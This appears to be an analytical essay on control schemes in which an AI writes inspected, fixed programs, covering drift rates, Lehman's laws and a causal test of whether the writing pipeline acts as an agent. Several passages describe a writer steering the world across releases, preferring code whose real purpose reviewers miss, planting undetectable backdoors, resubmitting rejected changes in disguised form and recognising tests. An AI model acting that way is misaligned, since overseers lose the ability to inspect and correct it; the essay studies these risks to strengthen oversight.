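# Narrow software that AI keeps rewriting, and whether it amounts to an acting agent

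## The plan to have AI write narrow software, and why it is meant to be safe

One way to get useful work from a powerful AI system without having to trust it is to have it write programs and let only those programs act. The AI, usually a large neural network whose workings nobody can read, writes a program for one bounded task. People and automatic tools inspect the program, and if it passes, it runs without further involvement from the network. AI safety researchers have proposed versions of this plan since 2023. Engineers have since built examples for clinical prediction, office paperwork and data-centre scheduling, mostly to improve performance, cut costs or make auditing easier rather than out of worry about the AI.

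Before a health insurer pays for certain drugs, somebody has to decide whether the patient qualifies. An AI that acts would read each chart and issue each decision, and its reasons would be somewhere in the network's weights. *Compiled AI* (Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that instead writes a short program once, from a written specification. In the paper's example, the program decides claims for a GLP-1 agonist, a type of diabetes and weight-loss drug. It approves the claim if the patient has type 2 diabetes, or if the patient's body mass index is at least 30 and earlier treatment has failed. Otherwise it denies the claim. Anyone can read that rule and disagree with it. The program has to pass four checks before it runs (security, syntax, a trial execution, and accuracy against known answers), and it then always makes the same decision given the same facts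 about a patient.

In this report, *narrow software* means a program that is built for one bounded task and does not change itself while it runs. The *writer* is the AI system that writes and rewrites it. A *release* is one version of the software, used until the next version replaces it. The *pipeline* is the writer, the checks, the people who approve releases and the running software, taken together. Hardly anyone would call the insurance program an agent, but it is much harder to say whether the pipeline around it is one.

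### Trusting a program without trusting its author

Joar Skalse, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, set out the argument in 2023. He started from three ways a person can come to trust an AI's answer: checking the answer directly, finding grounds to trust the network, or finding grounds to trust the training process that produced the network. Direct checking works only where answers are easy to check, and nobody yet knows how to do the other two reliably. Skalse proposed a fourth way, in which the network writes a readable program, the program produces the answer, and people check the program.

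His model for this was the mathematical proof. A reader who follows a proof line by line does not need to trust the mathematician. But to trust a chess move, a person must either trust the player or be good at chess. If the network writes a readable chess program instead of choosing moves, someone who can't judge the moves may still be able to judge the program.

Skalse's practical example was medical advice. Developers can train a language model not to recommend homeopathy and test it with trick questions, but they can be only fairly sure that it won't, because they cannot try every input. If the model instead writes an expert system, a program of explicit medical rules, someone reading the rules might be able to establish that no input leads to a recommendation of homeopathy.

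The comparison with proofs is a little generous, because a proof comes with an exact statement of what it proves, and no one has an exact statement of good medical advice. A reader of the expert system can establish only that particular bad things never happen, and somebody has to think of those things first. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, proposes a stricter version that solves part of this problem. People remain responsible for writing a formal specification, and the AI writes both the program and a proof that the program meets it. A proof checker of about 300 lines of Python then checks the proof. Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, reported success rates of 82% in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean, and expected them to rise soon.

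In discussing his proposal, Skalse conceded that some tasks will probably need opaque components if the program is to compete. One critic pointed out that strong chess play depends on valuing odd-looking features of a position merely because they correlate with winning. Skalse also conceded that the AI writing the code must at least be willing to produce it without backdoors that reviewers would miss. He thought this much easier to achieve than making a free-acting agent safe, because writing software is a "myopic" task, one that an AI can finish without any lasting goals. That seems right for a single program, but it is much less clear for one that the same AI revises every week for years.

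### Constructability

*Constructability*, a 2024 paper by Segerie and Gédéon of the Centre pour la sécurité de l'IA in France, turned the idea into an engineering routine. Development starts from a plainly written program. Language models submit each new feature or correction as a pull request, which is a proposed change that other people can read, test and refuse before it joins the rest of the code. Automatic reviewers, unit tests, simulations and human auditors examine the changes, and the version history shows when and why each one was added. The powerful model that writes the code stays confined to the laboratory.

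The authors contrast this with Voyager, an AI agent that plays Minecraft and writes itself new skills as it goes. They would validate the whole codebase and delete dangerous skills, such as fighting humans, before deploying anything, with "no continuous learning". They aim for a modest product, a housekeeping robot that can load a dishwasher but cannot learn. It would be assembled from many narrow programs, much as in Eric Drexler's earlier proposal for AI services. As evidence that plain code can achieve a lot, they cite the chess program Stockfish, which gained nearly 800 rating points before it used any neural network, while its code stayed at about 14,000 lines.

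Segerie and Gédéon also built a prototype to tell photographs of one class of flower, mostly daisies, from other photographs, a task at which plain code is traditionally bad. They drew up a small tree of parts (a flower has a head, leaves and a stem; the head has petals and a disk), cut the pictures into segments, and trained a small network to recognise each basic part, rather than one network on whole pictures. Two networks of 25 parameters, or adjustable numbers, then combined the results. The four part-detectors had 960 parameters each and were right about 90% of the time. The flower-head detector reached 85%. The full recogniser reached 76% on a set with equal numbers of flowers and non-flowers, where guessing gives 50%, while an ordinary network of about 1,000 parameters reached 92%.

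These figures differ between versions of the post. An earlier wording, quoted in a reader's comment, gave 79% instead of 76%, and an editing slip briefly made it 7%. The earlier wording also gave the size limit as 1,000 neurons, which would mean a far bigger network, but the authors confirmed in reply that they meant parameters on both sides of the comparison. The limit applies to each small network separately. The six networks have 3,890 parameters in total, so the composed recogniser was nearly four times the size of its rival, and it made three times as many mistakes.

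The most encouraging result is that the petal detector could be replaced with another, trained separately on slightly different data, with no noticeable loss. Reviewers need such replacements to work if they are to examine and repair one part at a time. But the image segments had to be sorted by hand, because the AI models tried for the task were too unreliable. Gédéon reported a more worrying problem on the project's Manifund funding page, *Investigating constructability as a safer approach to machine-learning*. A combining network can adapt to a part-detector that has learned the wrong task, so the whole system may score well while the part labelled "petal" detects something else.

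The prototype provides evidence about composing small networks, but the loop of AI-written pull requests remained future work. The project sought funding for that work on Manifund, which by April 2025 listed it as not funded, with $0 raised. One potential donor liked the direction but thought the project would most likely fail, and doubted that systems written entirely in plain code were practical for the kinds of AI that cause most concern. Segerie and Gédéon also presented the idea in an online seminar series on guaranteed safe AI, which listed a recording in February 2026.

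### What others have built

Progress since then has come mostly from people with other aims, and it weakens the donor's doubt, at least for well-defined tasks. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning*, gave a coding agent running on GPT-6 Astra the source code of 16 simulated tasks, including combat games, navigation and a lunar landing. The agent wrote control programs, revised them after trial runs, and produced final versions that ran without a model. Those programs beat standard learned controllers in 15 of the 16 tasks. They did worse at fine physical control. On nine walking and running tasks, where the agent worked only from recorded data, they averaged 59.9 points against 80.6 for the best learned method. The agent's access to source code in the 16 tasks was also an advantage that few real settings offer, because a place like a hospital has no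 source code to read.

Skalse's medical example exists in at least two forms. *A Proof-of-Concept for Explainable Disease Diagnosis Using Large Language Models* (Gemou and Lamprou, 2025) uses a language model to translate medical literature into logical rules, which a separate solver applies to a patient's data. It reports 95 to 100% accuracy in small tests on selected diseases. In *Medical Heuristic Learning* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a model writes a program of ordinary Python rules and improves it through small edits, and the system keeps every valid version. On medical datasets, the program predicted about as well as leading methods whose reasoning nobody can follow.

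Some AI-written rules already run at scale. Google's AlphaEvolve, a system that evolves programs using language models, rewrote the rule by which the company's Borg scheduler ranks machines for incoming work. According to *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (2026), AlphaEvolve developed the rule in a simulator built from past workloads, and Google then deployed it across its whole fleet. In *Man-Made Heuristics Are Dead. Long Live Code Generators!*, Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues (2025) generated rules for web caching and for network congestion, and the congestion rules fit directly into the Linux kernel. They aimed to tailor a rule to each deployment, which implies a new rule whenever the deployment changes.

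### The safety property

When they work as intended, these designs have a safety property with four parts. Only inspected programs act, and they stay unchanged until the next inspection. The AI that writes them can affect the world only through them, and a person can refuse or reverse any release without unacceptable loss.

The requirement that only inspected programs act excludes a network that sends the emails or moves the robot itself, as well as some arrangements that look compliant. In the insurance example of Trooskens and colleagues, the approval rule is plain code, but a language model still reads the doctor's notes and reports whether the patient has type 2 diabetes. The rule approves if the model's answer is yes, so a component that nobody has inspected effectively settles the case. The program sends implausible blood-sugar readings to a person, which catches wild errors but not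 a believable yes that is wrong. There is still a good reason to keep the model. On a benchmark of 5,680 invoices, pure code got 20.3% of the key fields right, while code that calls a model got 80.0%.

Inspection also requires understanding what a program does, which can be hard even when the code is legible. *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* (Herrmann and Pallez, 2025) examines short programs that a language model had evolved for packing items into as few bins as possible. One was a list of eleven if-then branches, and Herrmann and Pallez could work out by reading it that several branches never affect the result. Another was only a few lines long, but one line subtracted the neighbouring bin's score from each bin's score, and the two specialists needed several sets of experiments to find out what the program did, even though no one had tried to mislead them.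 A commenter on the constructability post brought up the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and concluded that a complete defence against malicious code would also have to catch every bug. Segerie and Gédéon adopt the working hypothesis that deep deception by the writer can be neglected, and an operator who relies on inspection should know about this assumption.

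The second part, fixity, rules out programs that learn from their users, fetch new rules or rewrite themselves, because inspecting the current version reveals little about what such a program will become. A fixed program may still respond to events, as when a scheduler follows the same rule all day but sends work to different machines at noon and at midnight.

The third part bars the writer from affecting the world in any other way. It gets no open internet connection, no account on the live system, and no conversations with customers. Constructability therefore needs a confined writer, and its authors go further and call for an international agreement to keep all powerful AI systems inside laboratories, though they concede that such coordination looks very unstable.

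Approval in name only does not satisfy the fourth part, and neither does a release that is no longer practical to withdraw because too much else depends on it. Version control helps because it keeps the old program, but restoring that program does not undo what the new one did in the meantime. If the new program wrongly denied a patient's claim in March and the insurer restores the old rule in April, the patient has still gone without the drug.

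### The objection

All four parts concern a single release, or the step from one release to the next. The objection is about the whole series.

1. Useful software must keep changing, because its surroundings change.
2. The writer makes the changes.
3. The changes respond to the effects of earlier releases.
4. So the writer steers the world through its releases.

Suppose the insurer asks the writer to keep spending on the drug within a budget. The first release approves patients whose earlier treatment has failed. Doctors notice, and they record failed treatments more carefully or count more treatments as failures. Spending rises, and the writer proposes a release that requires two failed treatments. Doctors adapt again. Every version is short, readable and fixed while it runs, and a reviewer could defend each change. But after twenty releases, the writer has changed how doctors treat patients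 and what they record, by observing the effects of its earlier releases.

Some of the designers describe such a loop themselves. Trooskens and colleagues call their arrangement an "evolutionary system", in which measurements from live use guide the next round of code. Xu and colleagues count it as a strength that their rules can be revised when the data change. Even constructability is a method for improving a program step by step. Its refusal of continuous learning applies only to the running program, not to changes made between versions.

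Each premise still needs testing separately, because the conclusion is only as strong as the weakest of them. An assessor can check the first by finding out how often a given kind of software needs rewriting. If a dosing table lasts five years, there are few successive versions to worry about. The third premise, and the step from it to the conclusion, depend on whether the writer and its software together form an agent, roughly a system that would behave differently if its actions affected the world differently. A writer that only repairs departures from a fixed specification may not qualify. Operators can also try to make the third premise false by limiting what the writer sees of earlier results and what it can pursue from one release to the next. The time between releases affects both the first and third premises, because it must be short enough for the task, but shorter intervals give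 the writer more rounds of feedback each year.

Human sign-off could weaken the second premise, because the writer does not make the changes alone if people really choose among them. That depends on which decisions reach a person and whether reviewers are able to say no. Staged releases and the ability to revert them don't challenge any of the three premises, but they limit how far the writer could steer before somebody stopped it. These safeguards are hardest to maintain when an update is urgent.

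## Estimating how often narrow software must be rewritten

The claim that useful software must keep changing is much older than AI-written code. In 1968 IBM asked one of its engineers, Meir Lehman, to investigate how its programmers worked. He saw there that programs that work still need a great deal of changing, and he spent much of the next thirty years on that problem.

Some programs don't need continual rewriting. A sorting routine, for example, is finished once it returns the same items in the right order. Lehman and Ramil, in *Evolution in Software and Related Areas*, call a program S-type if its users accept a formal specification as a complete statement of the problem and the only test is whether the program meets it. If users later want something different, they need a new specification, and a program written to meet it is by definition a new program.

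An E-type program does a job in the world, such as working out the tax on a sale, and people judge it by how well it does that job today. No specification covers the whole job, so the program also relies on assumptions, which can go out of date while the code stays the same. The insurer's rule for diabetes drugs is E-type, no matter how short and readable it is.

### Lehman's laws and the evidence for them

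Three of Lehman's eight laws about E-type programs are relevant to the objection. The first is that a program in use becomes less and less satisfactory unless people keep adapting it. The seventh is that users will see its quality as declining unless its maintainers keep up with changes in its surroundings. The eighth is that the process of revising software is a feedback system with many loops.

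Part of the feedback begins as soon as a program goes into use. *On the evolution of Lehman's Laws* (Godfrey and German, 2013) quotes Lehman as saying, "The moment you install that program, the environment changes." People reorganise their work around the program, discover what it can't do and start to expect more. Earlier releases therefore create some of the need for each new one, which ties the first premise of the objection to the third. The writer is responding to an effect of its own work when doctors change how they record failed treatments because of the insurer's last rule, but not when a new tax law forces a rewrite.

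Lehman had little data to support his laws. He began with IBM's operating system OS/360, counting its modules at each release, and later added a few other systems. Chong and then Lawrence objected that his analysis was not statistically significant. In *Laws of Software Evolution Revisited*, Lehman replied that he had never claimed to derive the laws from statistics, and could not have done so with "five or so systems" and at best some twenty data points. He had used the fitted curves only to help him interpret a process he knew at first hand, and he admitted that statistical support might come later but had not come yet. This is a fair defence of a theory in progress, but the laws remain one experienced observer's generalisations.

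Later researchers had far more data, mostly from open-source projects. *The Evolution of the Laws of Software Evolution* (Herraiz, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2013) lists nine such studies. All nine supported the first law and the sixth, that a program's functions must keep growing to satisfy its users. Most rejected the laws about rising complexity and steady rates of work. One of the nine, *Towards a better understanding of software evolution* (Neamtiu, Xie and Chen, 2011), covered 705 releases of nine programs over a combined 108 years. Only the first and sixth laws held for every program.

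This support is weaker than it looks. Neamtiu and his co-authors tested the first law by checking whether the number of changes was above zero, in programs they had chosen partly because developers were actively maintaining them. The law is that software gets worse if people leave it alone, but this test shows only that maintained software changes. Herraiz and colleagues remark that projects that have stopped evolving cannot count as E-type, and on that reading the first law can hardly fail. The test of the eighth law checked whether growth slowed along a particular curve, which is little evidence of whether one release creates the need for another.

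The laws also give no rate of change. Among the nine programs, the database SQLite had 172 releases in eight and a half years, or about one every two and a half weeks. Bison, a tool for building parsers, had 33 in 22 years, or one every eight months. Both fit the first law, so someone judging an AI pipeline needs to know which of the two a program resembles. Even these figures show only how often developers chose to publish a release, not how often users needed one.

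### Measuring drift

*Drift* is change in a program's surroundings that makes the program fit its task less well. To measure it, an operator holds one release fixed, runs it on data from later and later dates, and records its loss, meaning whatever measure of error matters for the task. If the loss grows roughly in a straight line, then

L(a) = L(0) + r × a,

where a is the age of the release and r is the drift rate. An operator who can tolerate an extra loss D can keep the release for a time of about D/r. The best interval may be shorter or longer than that, since it also depends on what each release costs.

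*AsmRAG* (2026), a paper on malware detection, provides data for a worked example. It tests detectors on files from four successive periods between June 2023 and December 2024, using the F1 score, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct. EMBER, a detector that relies on surface features of a file, scored 94.8, 93.6, 92.2 and 90.5 out of 100. A best-fit line through these scores, each placed at the middle of its period, falls by about 0.32 points a month. The paper's own detector, which looks for known samples whose code does similar things, went from 96.8 to 95.1, a drop of about 0.13 points a month. If an operator can accept a loss of at most two points, EMBER stays usable for about six months and the other detector for nearly sixteen.

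A single series like this can mislead because some months have harder cases. *Drift Happens* (2026) addresses this by training models up to many different cutoff dates and testing each one on every later period. If M(i, j) is the accuracy in period j of a model trained up to period i, the average of M(i, i + a) over all i gives the accuracy at age a, regardless of how hard any one period is. A pipeline with version control already has most of what this method needs, since the operator can run every old release on this month's data without returning any to service.

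Short tests have little power to detect slow drift. In *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection* (2026), a frozen detector's catch rate fell by 0.26 points a month over nine months, which was statistically indistinguishable from no change. The decline totaled about two points over the whole test, while the monthly figures had a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The result is compatible with both no drift and drift almost as fast as EMBER's.

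The choice of loss can also hide drift. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes a malware detector trained on three months of files and tested on each later month. Its ROC-AUC, which measures how well it ranks malicious files above harmless ones (1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing), never dropped below 0.9986. That score alone would have given little reason to replace the detector. But over the same period, an alarm threshold meant to flag 0.1% of harmless files flagged 0.35% in one month and 0.62% in another. Malware families the detector had never seen grew from 1.3% to 18% of a month's malware, and it caught only 70 to 96% of those, compared with 97 to 99% of the familiar ones. In the last two months, the original detector missed 3.8% of malware, while a version retrained every month missed 0.5%.

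A more basic limitation of all these tests is that they replay archived data through a program that was not in use when the data arose. The malware authors in the archive could not react to a detector they never met, so a replay captures outside change but misses the change caused by the program's own use, which Lehman stressed. The insurer would have the same problem, since charts written before its new rule can't show how doctors respond to it. To estimate that response, the insurer could apply the rule in some regions and see whether recorded treatment failures rise only there.

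### Three classes of software

**Nearly static software** has a specification that settles almost everything the program must do. Examples are sorting routines, unit converters and the short proof checker in Tegmark's proposal. They don't drift while the specification stays the same, although Lehman and Ramil concede that even S-type software needs adapting as the world around it changes. Of the nine open-source programs, Bison probably comes closest to this class. Its code still grew sixfold, but much of such growth is new function that a user could do without. The first premise is close to false for this class, so the objection has little force here. An operator should still be cautious about putting a program in this class after only a brief test. A second malware detector in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* caught between 99.85% and 99.96% of malware throughout a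 four-month test, even though malware detection is not a static task.

**Slowly drifting software** depends on people and institutions that change for their own reasons. *dashi* (2026), which presents a software library for tracking changes in datasets, gives ageing populations and evolving treatment guidelines as typical causes in medicine. It warns that the resulting losses may go unnoticed until somebody revises the model. The insurance rule would belong in this group if doctors did not respond to it. A yearly or quarterly review may be enough for many such programs, but having no opponent does not guarantee that. *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) reports on a program that predicted which questions on the Stack Exchange forums would draw engagement. Over 52 weeks without changes, its ROC-AUC fell from about 0.76 to below 0.45, which is worse than chance. Physical conditions can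 change even faster. *Hybrid Edge-HPC Systems for Low-Latency Data-Driven Inference* (2026) plots the errors of models built from fluid simulations and live sensor readings against the hours since each model was made.

**Software facing opponents** drifts because somebody gains from making it fail. Botnets, networks of hijacked computers, generate huge numbers of domain names so that blocking a few won't cut them off from their controllers. Lee, Jung and Jeong (2026), in *DRIFT*, trained three existing detectors of such names on data from single years and tested them on every later year up to 2025. Missed detections rose sharply as the gap between training and test years widened. Retraining helped only briefly, and detectors trained on 2023 data started well but deteriorated within a year or two. Some of the decline came from changes in legitimate domains, since about a third of the entries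 on a list of popular domains change each year. Even the paper's new detector mistakes "jgpnis", the public transport service of the Serbian city of Niš, for a botnet domain.

Opponents can also change their pace, which makes an old drift rate a poor guide. On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that attackers have adopted teams of AI agents designed for testing defences. These agents work faster than people, search exhaustively, learn immediately from failure and cost little to run. They can find in minutes a forgotten key that might have gone unnoticed for years. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* adds that one security firm has tracked 10,848 services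 running such tools.

Not all defensive software now needs rewriting many times faster. The agency found no attackers exploiting new kinds of weakness, and it said that good practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC likewise expects AI to raise the speed, scale and efficiency of attacks more than it changes what attackers want. Much of the agency's advice should last, such as closing services to outsiders and limiting how many requests an account can make. A closed service stays closed whoever is attacking, but a detector can stop working when attackers change what they do. The agents are noisy and easy to spot at present, but the NCSC warns that later ones may be stealthier, and a detector tuned to the noise would then need replacing. Faster attacks already leave less time to fix known faults, though a hurried patch can also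 do harm.

### What an update changes

A drift rate shows how soon a release needs attention but not how much of the work falls to the writer. Often only a few numbers need changing. In *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection*, alarm thresholds fitted to one collection of malware missed about half of the malware in another. The paper's remedy is to refit the threshold on files from the new source and leave the rest of the detector alone. A fixed script can do that, and it can also rebuild the sensor models or retrain the forum program, which its developers retrained every 13 weeks. Where a script makes the changes, the objection's second premise is false because the writer does not make them, and the writer may have almost nothing to do even when drift is fast.

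Small updates are also cheaper, but they may not achieve the same results. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) compares ways of maintaining a predictive model over nine yearly windows, including recalibrating it (correcting its stated probabilities without rebuilding it) and retraining it every year. Retraining was the best on average at telling cases apart, but each update was assumed to cost five times as much. Recalibration made the probabilities more accurate on average than leaving the model alone, but their accuracy varied more from year to year.

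Knowing that only the parameters changed is little reassurance by itself. Nearly everything a neural network has learned is in its parameters, so retraining one can amount to replacing the program with another that nobody can read. Changing even one readable number can change a policy. The code may have changed by only a single digit when the insurer began to require two failed treatments instead of one.

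Fault repairs make a program meet its existing specification, and operators can often install them without other changes. The developers of Samba, which lets Windows and Unix machines share files, keep maintenance branches that mostly receive fixes and a development branch for new features. Neamtiu and colleagues found that the development branch grew faster than the square of its age, while the two maintenance branches they measured grew roughly in proportion to their age or more slowly.

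Other updates change what the program is for. Lehman's sixth law covers these, and he kept it separate from the first because the cause is different. Developers leave features out of a first release for lack of time or money, users come to resent the gaps, and the program grows to fill them, even if its surroundings have not changed. If an operator refuses such an update, the program still does its original job as well as before, so an assessor should not count these updates as evidence that the software *must* change. The assessor should be especially suspicious of updates proposed by the AI that writes the software.

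### Writing a more general program instead

There is evidence that designers can reduce rewrites by making a program more general. *Moirae* (2026) compares narrow detectors of Android malware, trained on apps from 2011 to 2016, with a team of AI agents that received no special training for the task. One narrow detector's accuracy fell from 92.46% on apps from 2017 to 61.50% on apps from 2021, while the agents' accuracy stayed between about 87% and 92%. *MARD* (2026) reports a similar pattern for another team of agents, whose F1 score stayed above 84% for five years, while that of a detector designed for continual retraining fell to 71%.

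Some of this advantage may come from an uneven test. The narrow detectors had no data from after 2016, but the general models behind such agents were probably trained on text written long after 2021, including descriptions of the malware in the test. *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection* acknowledges in its results that its nine months fall inside the "knowledge horizon" of its models. A fairer comparison would use only malware newer than the general model. The general agents in *Moirae* still caught only about 77% of malicious apps by 2021, because some malware did nothing suspicious while they monitored it.

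A more general program adapts more while it runs. A narrow detector applies the rule that reviewers saw, whereas the agents explore each app and judge it afresh. Much of what a rewrite would have changed between releases therefore changes from one case to the next, inside a network that nobody can read. The network's weights may stay fixed for years, but inspecting it before release reveals much less about what it will do. A program general enough never to need rewriting would be the free-acting AI that the plan was supposed to replace.

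There are less drastic versions. Lee and colleagues train their detector to learn features of domain names that stay stable over the years, and the detector is opaque but still only classifies names. Engineers can sometimes verify a controller for a whole family of environments, so that it needs no rewrite until conditions fall outside that family. Readable rules can also be made more general. Instead of fixing the body mass index threshold at 30, the insurer's program could look up the current figure in a published guideline. A change in the guideline would then not require a new release, but whoever edits the guideline could change which patients get the drug without needing approval from a reviewer at the insurer.

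## Testing whether the AI and its software together form an agent

An AI can release a new version of its software every week without steering anything. The objection that the two together form an agent holds only if new releases respond to what earlier ones did to the world. A version history seldom shows whether they do, because it records what changed and when, but not what would have happened otherwise. One definition of an agent is precise enough for an operator to test with an experiment.

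### A causal definition

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy, or rule for choosing actions, if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets prices to make a profit is an agent under this definition, because it would set different prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to them. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. Definitions that consider only what a system actually does can misclassify the rock as an agent, because it stops the water perfectly.

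Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, which can go left or right. There is ice on the ground, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse's chance of getting the cheese is

going right: pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70

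going left: p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = 0.075 + 0.225 = 0.30

so it goes right. Now suppose that somebody changes q to 0.1 and the mouse finds out over many trials. The two chances swap, and the mouse starts going left. It would also go left if the cheese stayed where it was but the ice became so slippery that p fell to 0.25. If both changes happened together, going right would be best again. A clockwork toy that always goes right does as well as the mouse at first, but it keeps going right when only one of the two numbers has changed.

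The change has to last, and the mouse needs a chance to learn about it. If somebody moves the cheese once, after the mouse has formed its habits, the mouse will go the wrong way, but that isn't evidence against its being an agent.

A second kind of experiment can show what the mouse wants. Suppose its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese. A mouse that cares only about cheese will stop adjusting to the ice, while one that likes the right-hand square for its own sake will continue. Kenton and colleagues use this test to distinguish outcomes an agent pursues for their own sake from those it pursues only as a means to others.

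A thermostat alone is not an agent under this definition, because it would keep switching on the heater in a cold room even if somebody rewired the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. The same is true of a policy produced by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error. The policy stops adapting once engineers freeze it, but the training process would have produced a different policy in a different world. Kenton and colleagues conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

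A release is like the frozen policy. The insurer's rule about failed treatments stays the same however doctors respond to it, and on its own it is no more an agent than the thermostat is. The pipeline, however, contains the process that created the rule. That process keeps running after the rule goes into use, using results from the live system, so there is more reason to include it than to include the thermostat's designers.

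### Running the test on a pipeline

Kenton and colleagues worked through their examples on paper. An operator could run a version of the same experiment on a real pipeline, and for the insurer it might go like this:

1. Build a sandbox, a simulated copy of the task in which the program decides claims and simulated doctors and patients respond. Let the pipeline produce several releases there, and repeat the whole run, because a language model may write different programs from the same material.
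2. Change what the program's decisions do. In the ordinary sandbox, a stricter rule lowers total spending. In the altered one it raises spending, because patients who are refused the drug later need expensive hospital care.
3. Tell the pipeline through the channels it normally uses, such as monthly spending reports, and give it several releases in which to respond.
4. Compare the two series. If the rule gets stricter in the ordinary sandbox and looser in the altered one, the pipeline is probably adapting to the effects of its own decisions.
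5. Repeat both runs after telling the pipeline that staff will ignore the program's decisions. If the releases still differ in the same way, something else in the reports is causing the difference.

A positive result is stronger evidence than a negative one. The pipeline may fail to adapt because it never detected the change, because the same rule was best in both sandboxes, or because the writer recognised that it was being tested. The formal guarantee that the method finds all the agents and no others also requires every agent to choose the best option and always break ties the same way. Language models do neither reliably, which is another reason to repeat the runs.

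The result also depends on which outcome the operator varies. Suppose the writer sees only a written specification and a set of test cases, and revises the program until every case passes. It would respond if somebody changed the test cases, but not if stricter rules began to raise spending. It is therefore an agent with regard to the test results but not with regard to spending. So the objection mostly doesn't apply to a writer that only repairs departures from a specification, as long as the specification really is fixed.

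That proviso is easy to break by accident. Kenton and colleagues discuss a recommendation system that one of them, Tom Everitt, had earlier proposed with other researchers as a safe design. It maximised the clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of actual clicks, which was meant to remove any incentive to change people's opinions. But engineers commonly fit such a model to past users' clicks. If people start to respond differently to what they see, the model changes, and so do the recommendations. The insurer would reopen the loop in the same way if it drew up new test cases each quarter from the latest claims.

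If the pipeline does adapt, the operator needs to know which component is responsible. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a learning system with a critic that estimates how good each action would be and an actor that picks the action with the highest estimate. The actor adapts only when the critic's estimates change, so it does nothing new if the world changes but the critic stays fixed. Analysing the parts separately can also mislead. If a diagram shows the critic as the only agent and the actor as machinery, a standard analysis will wrongly indicate that the system is not trying to influence the world. An operator should therefore test the whole pipeline first and then its parts.

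The operator can test the parts by changing one at a time and repeating the runs. First, the operator can replace the reviewers with a script that approves everything that passes the automatic checks. If the releases still adapt to the altered sandbox, the adaptation does not depend on the reviewers. Then the operator can bring the reviewers back and let the writer code only the changes that people describe to it. If the releases still adapt, people can make the adaptation themselves, and if not, the adaptation depended on the writer's freedom to choose the changes.

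The reviewers are also part of the writer's environment. In another of the paper's examples, a person can override an agent's actions, and the agent's best policy generally depends on how the person does so. To test whether the writer adapts to its reviewers, an operator can change what they reject and check whether its later proposals change too. Some adaptation is welcome, since a writer should stop proposing things that reviewers have good reason to refuse, but it is less welcome if the writer resubmits a rejected change in a form they are less likely to notice.

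### Releases as long actions

A second argument, from the mathematics of planning, supports a similar conclusion. Reinforcement learning usually treats the world as a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state, the agent takes an action and receives a reward, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the old state and the action. Each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by γ, a number between 0 and 1.

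Real decisions are often about longer courses of action, such as whether to travel to a distant city. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, added these to the theory as *options*. An option has a set of states in which it can start, a policy to follow while it runs, and a rule for when it stops. A release fits this description well, since it can start once it has passed inspection, its code is the policy, and it stops when the next release replaces it. Like a release, an option can respond to events while it runs and can end after a fixed time.

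Suppose release o starts in state s, runs for τ steps and leaves the world in state s'. The total discounted reward from then on is

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(τ−1) r_τ + γ^τ (r_(τ+1) + γr_(τ+2) + …)

The terms before the bracket arrive while o is running. The bracket contains everything that comes later, and if the writer also chooses later releases as well as possible, its expected value is V(s'), the value of being in state s'. The best choice in state s is therefore the release that achieves the maximum in

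V(s) = max over o of E[ r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(τ−1) r_τ + γ^τ V(s') ]

where E means the expected value and the maximum is over all releases that would pass inspection. Sutton and colleagues showed that this works for any fixed set of options. Choosing among them is itself a well-defined decision problem, and the standard methods of planning and learning apply to it. A single action is simply an option that lasts one step. With τ = 1 and only single actions to choose from, the equation becomes

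V(s) = max over a of E[ r₁ + γV(s') ]

which is the standard equation for an ordinary agent. An AI that acts every second and an AI that releases a program every month can therefore be solving the same kind of problem with actions of different lengths.

Steering enters through the term γ^τ V(s'). Suppose γ^τ is 0.9 and the writer has two candidate releases. Release A earns 10 while it runs and leaves the world in a state worth 50, for a total of 10 + 0.9 × 50 = 55. Release B earns only 8, but it gets doctors to keep records in a way that later releases can exploit. That leaves a state worth 60, for a total of 8 + 0.9 × 60 = 62, so the writer chooses B. A reviewer who reads B's code will find a readable rule that performs slightly worse than A, but won't find the reason the writer preferred it.

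An agent limited to long, fixed actions can still be capable. In one of the paper's examples, an agent has to cross a map using only seven controllers, each of which takes it all the way to a particular landmark. Its best route takes 600 steps, about 41% more than the 425 needed by an agent that can choose every step. Long actions can also make planning easier. In a building with four rooms, an agent that planned with routes to doorways had a complete plan after two rounds of calculation. When it planned with single steps, most of its value estimates were still zero at that point.

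Restrictions do help prevent an outcome when no sequence of permitted actions leads to it. In the same building, an agent limited to the doorway routes could not plan a path to a target in the middle of a room. Inspection can similarly limit a writer, but only if reviewers consider where a series of releases could lead as well as what each one does.

Sutton and colleagues also proved that an agent that drops an option whenever switching to another looks better never does worse by its own measure. On the map with landmarks, this cut the journey from 600 steps to 474. A writer that can request an emergency release at any time gains a similar advantage.

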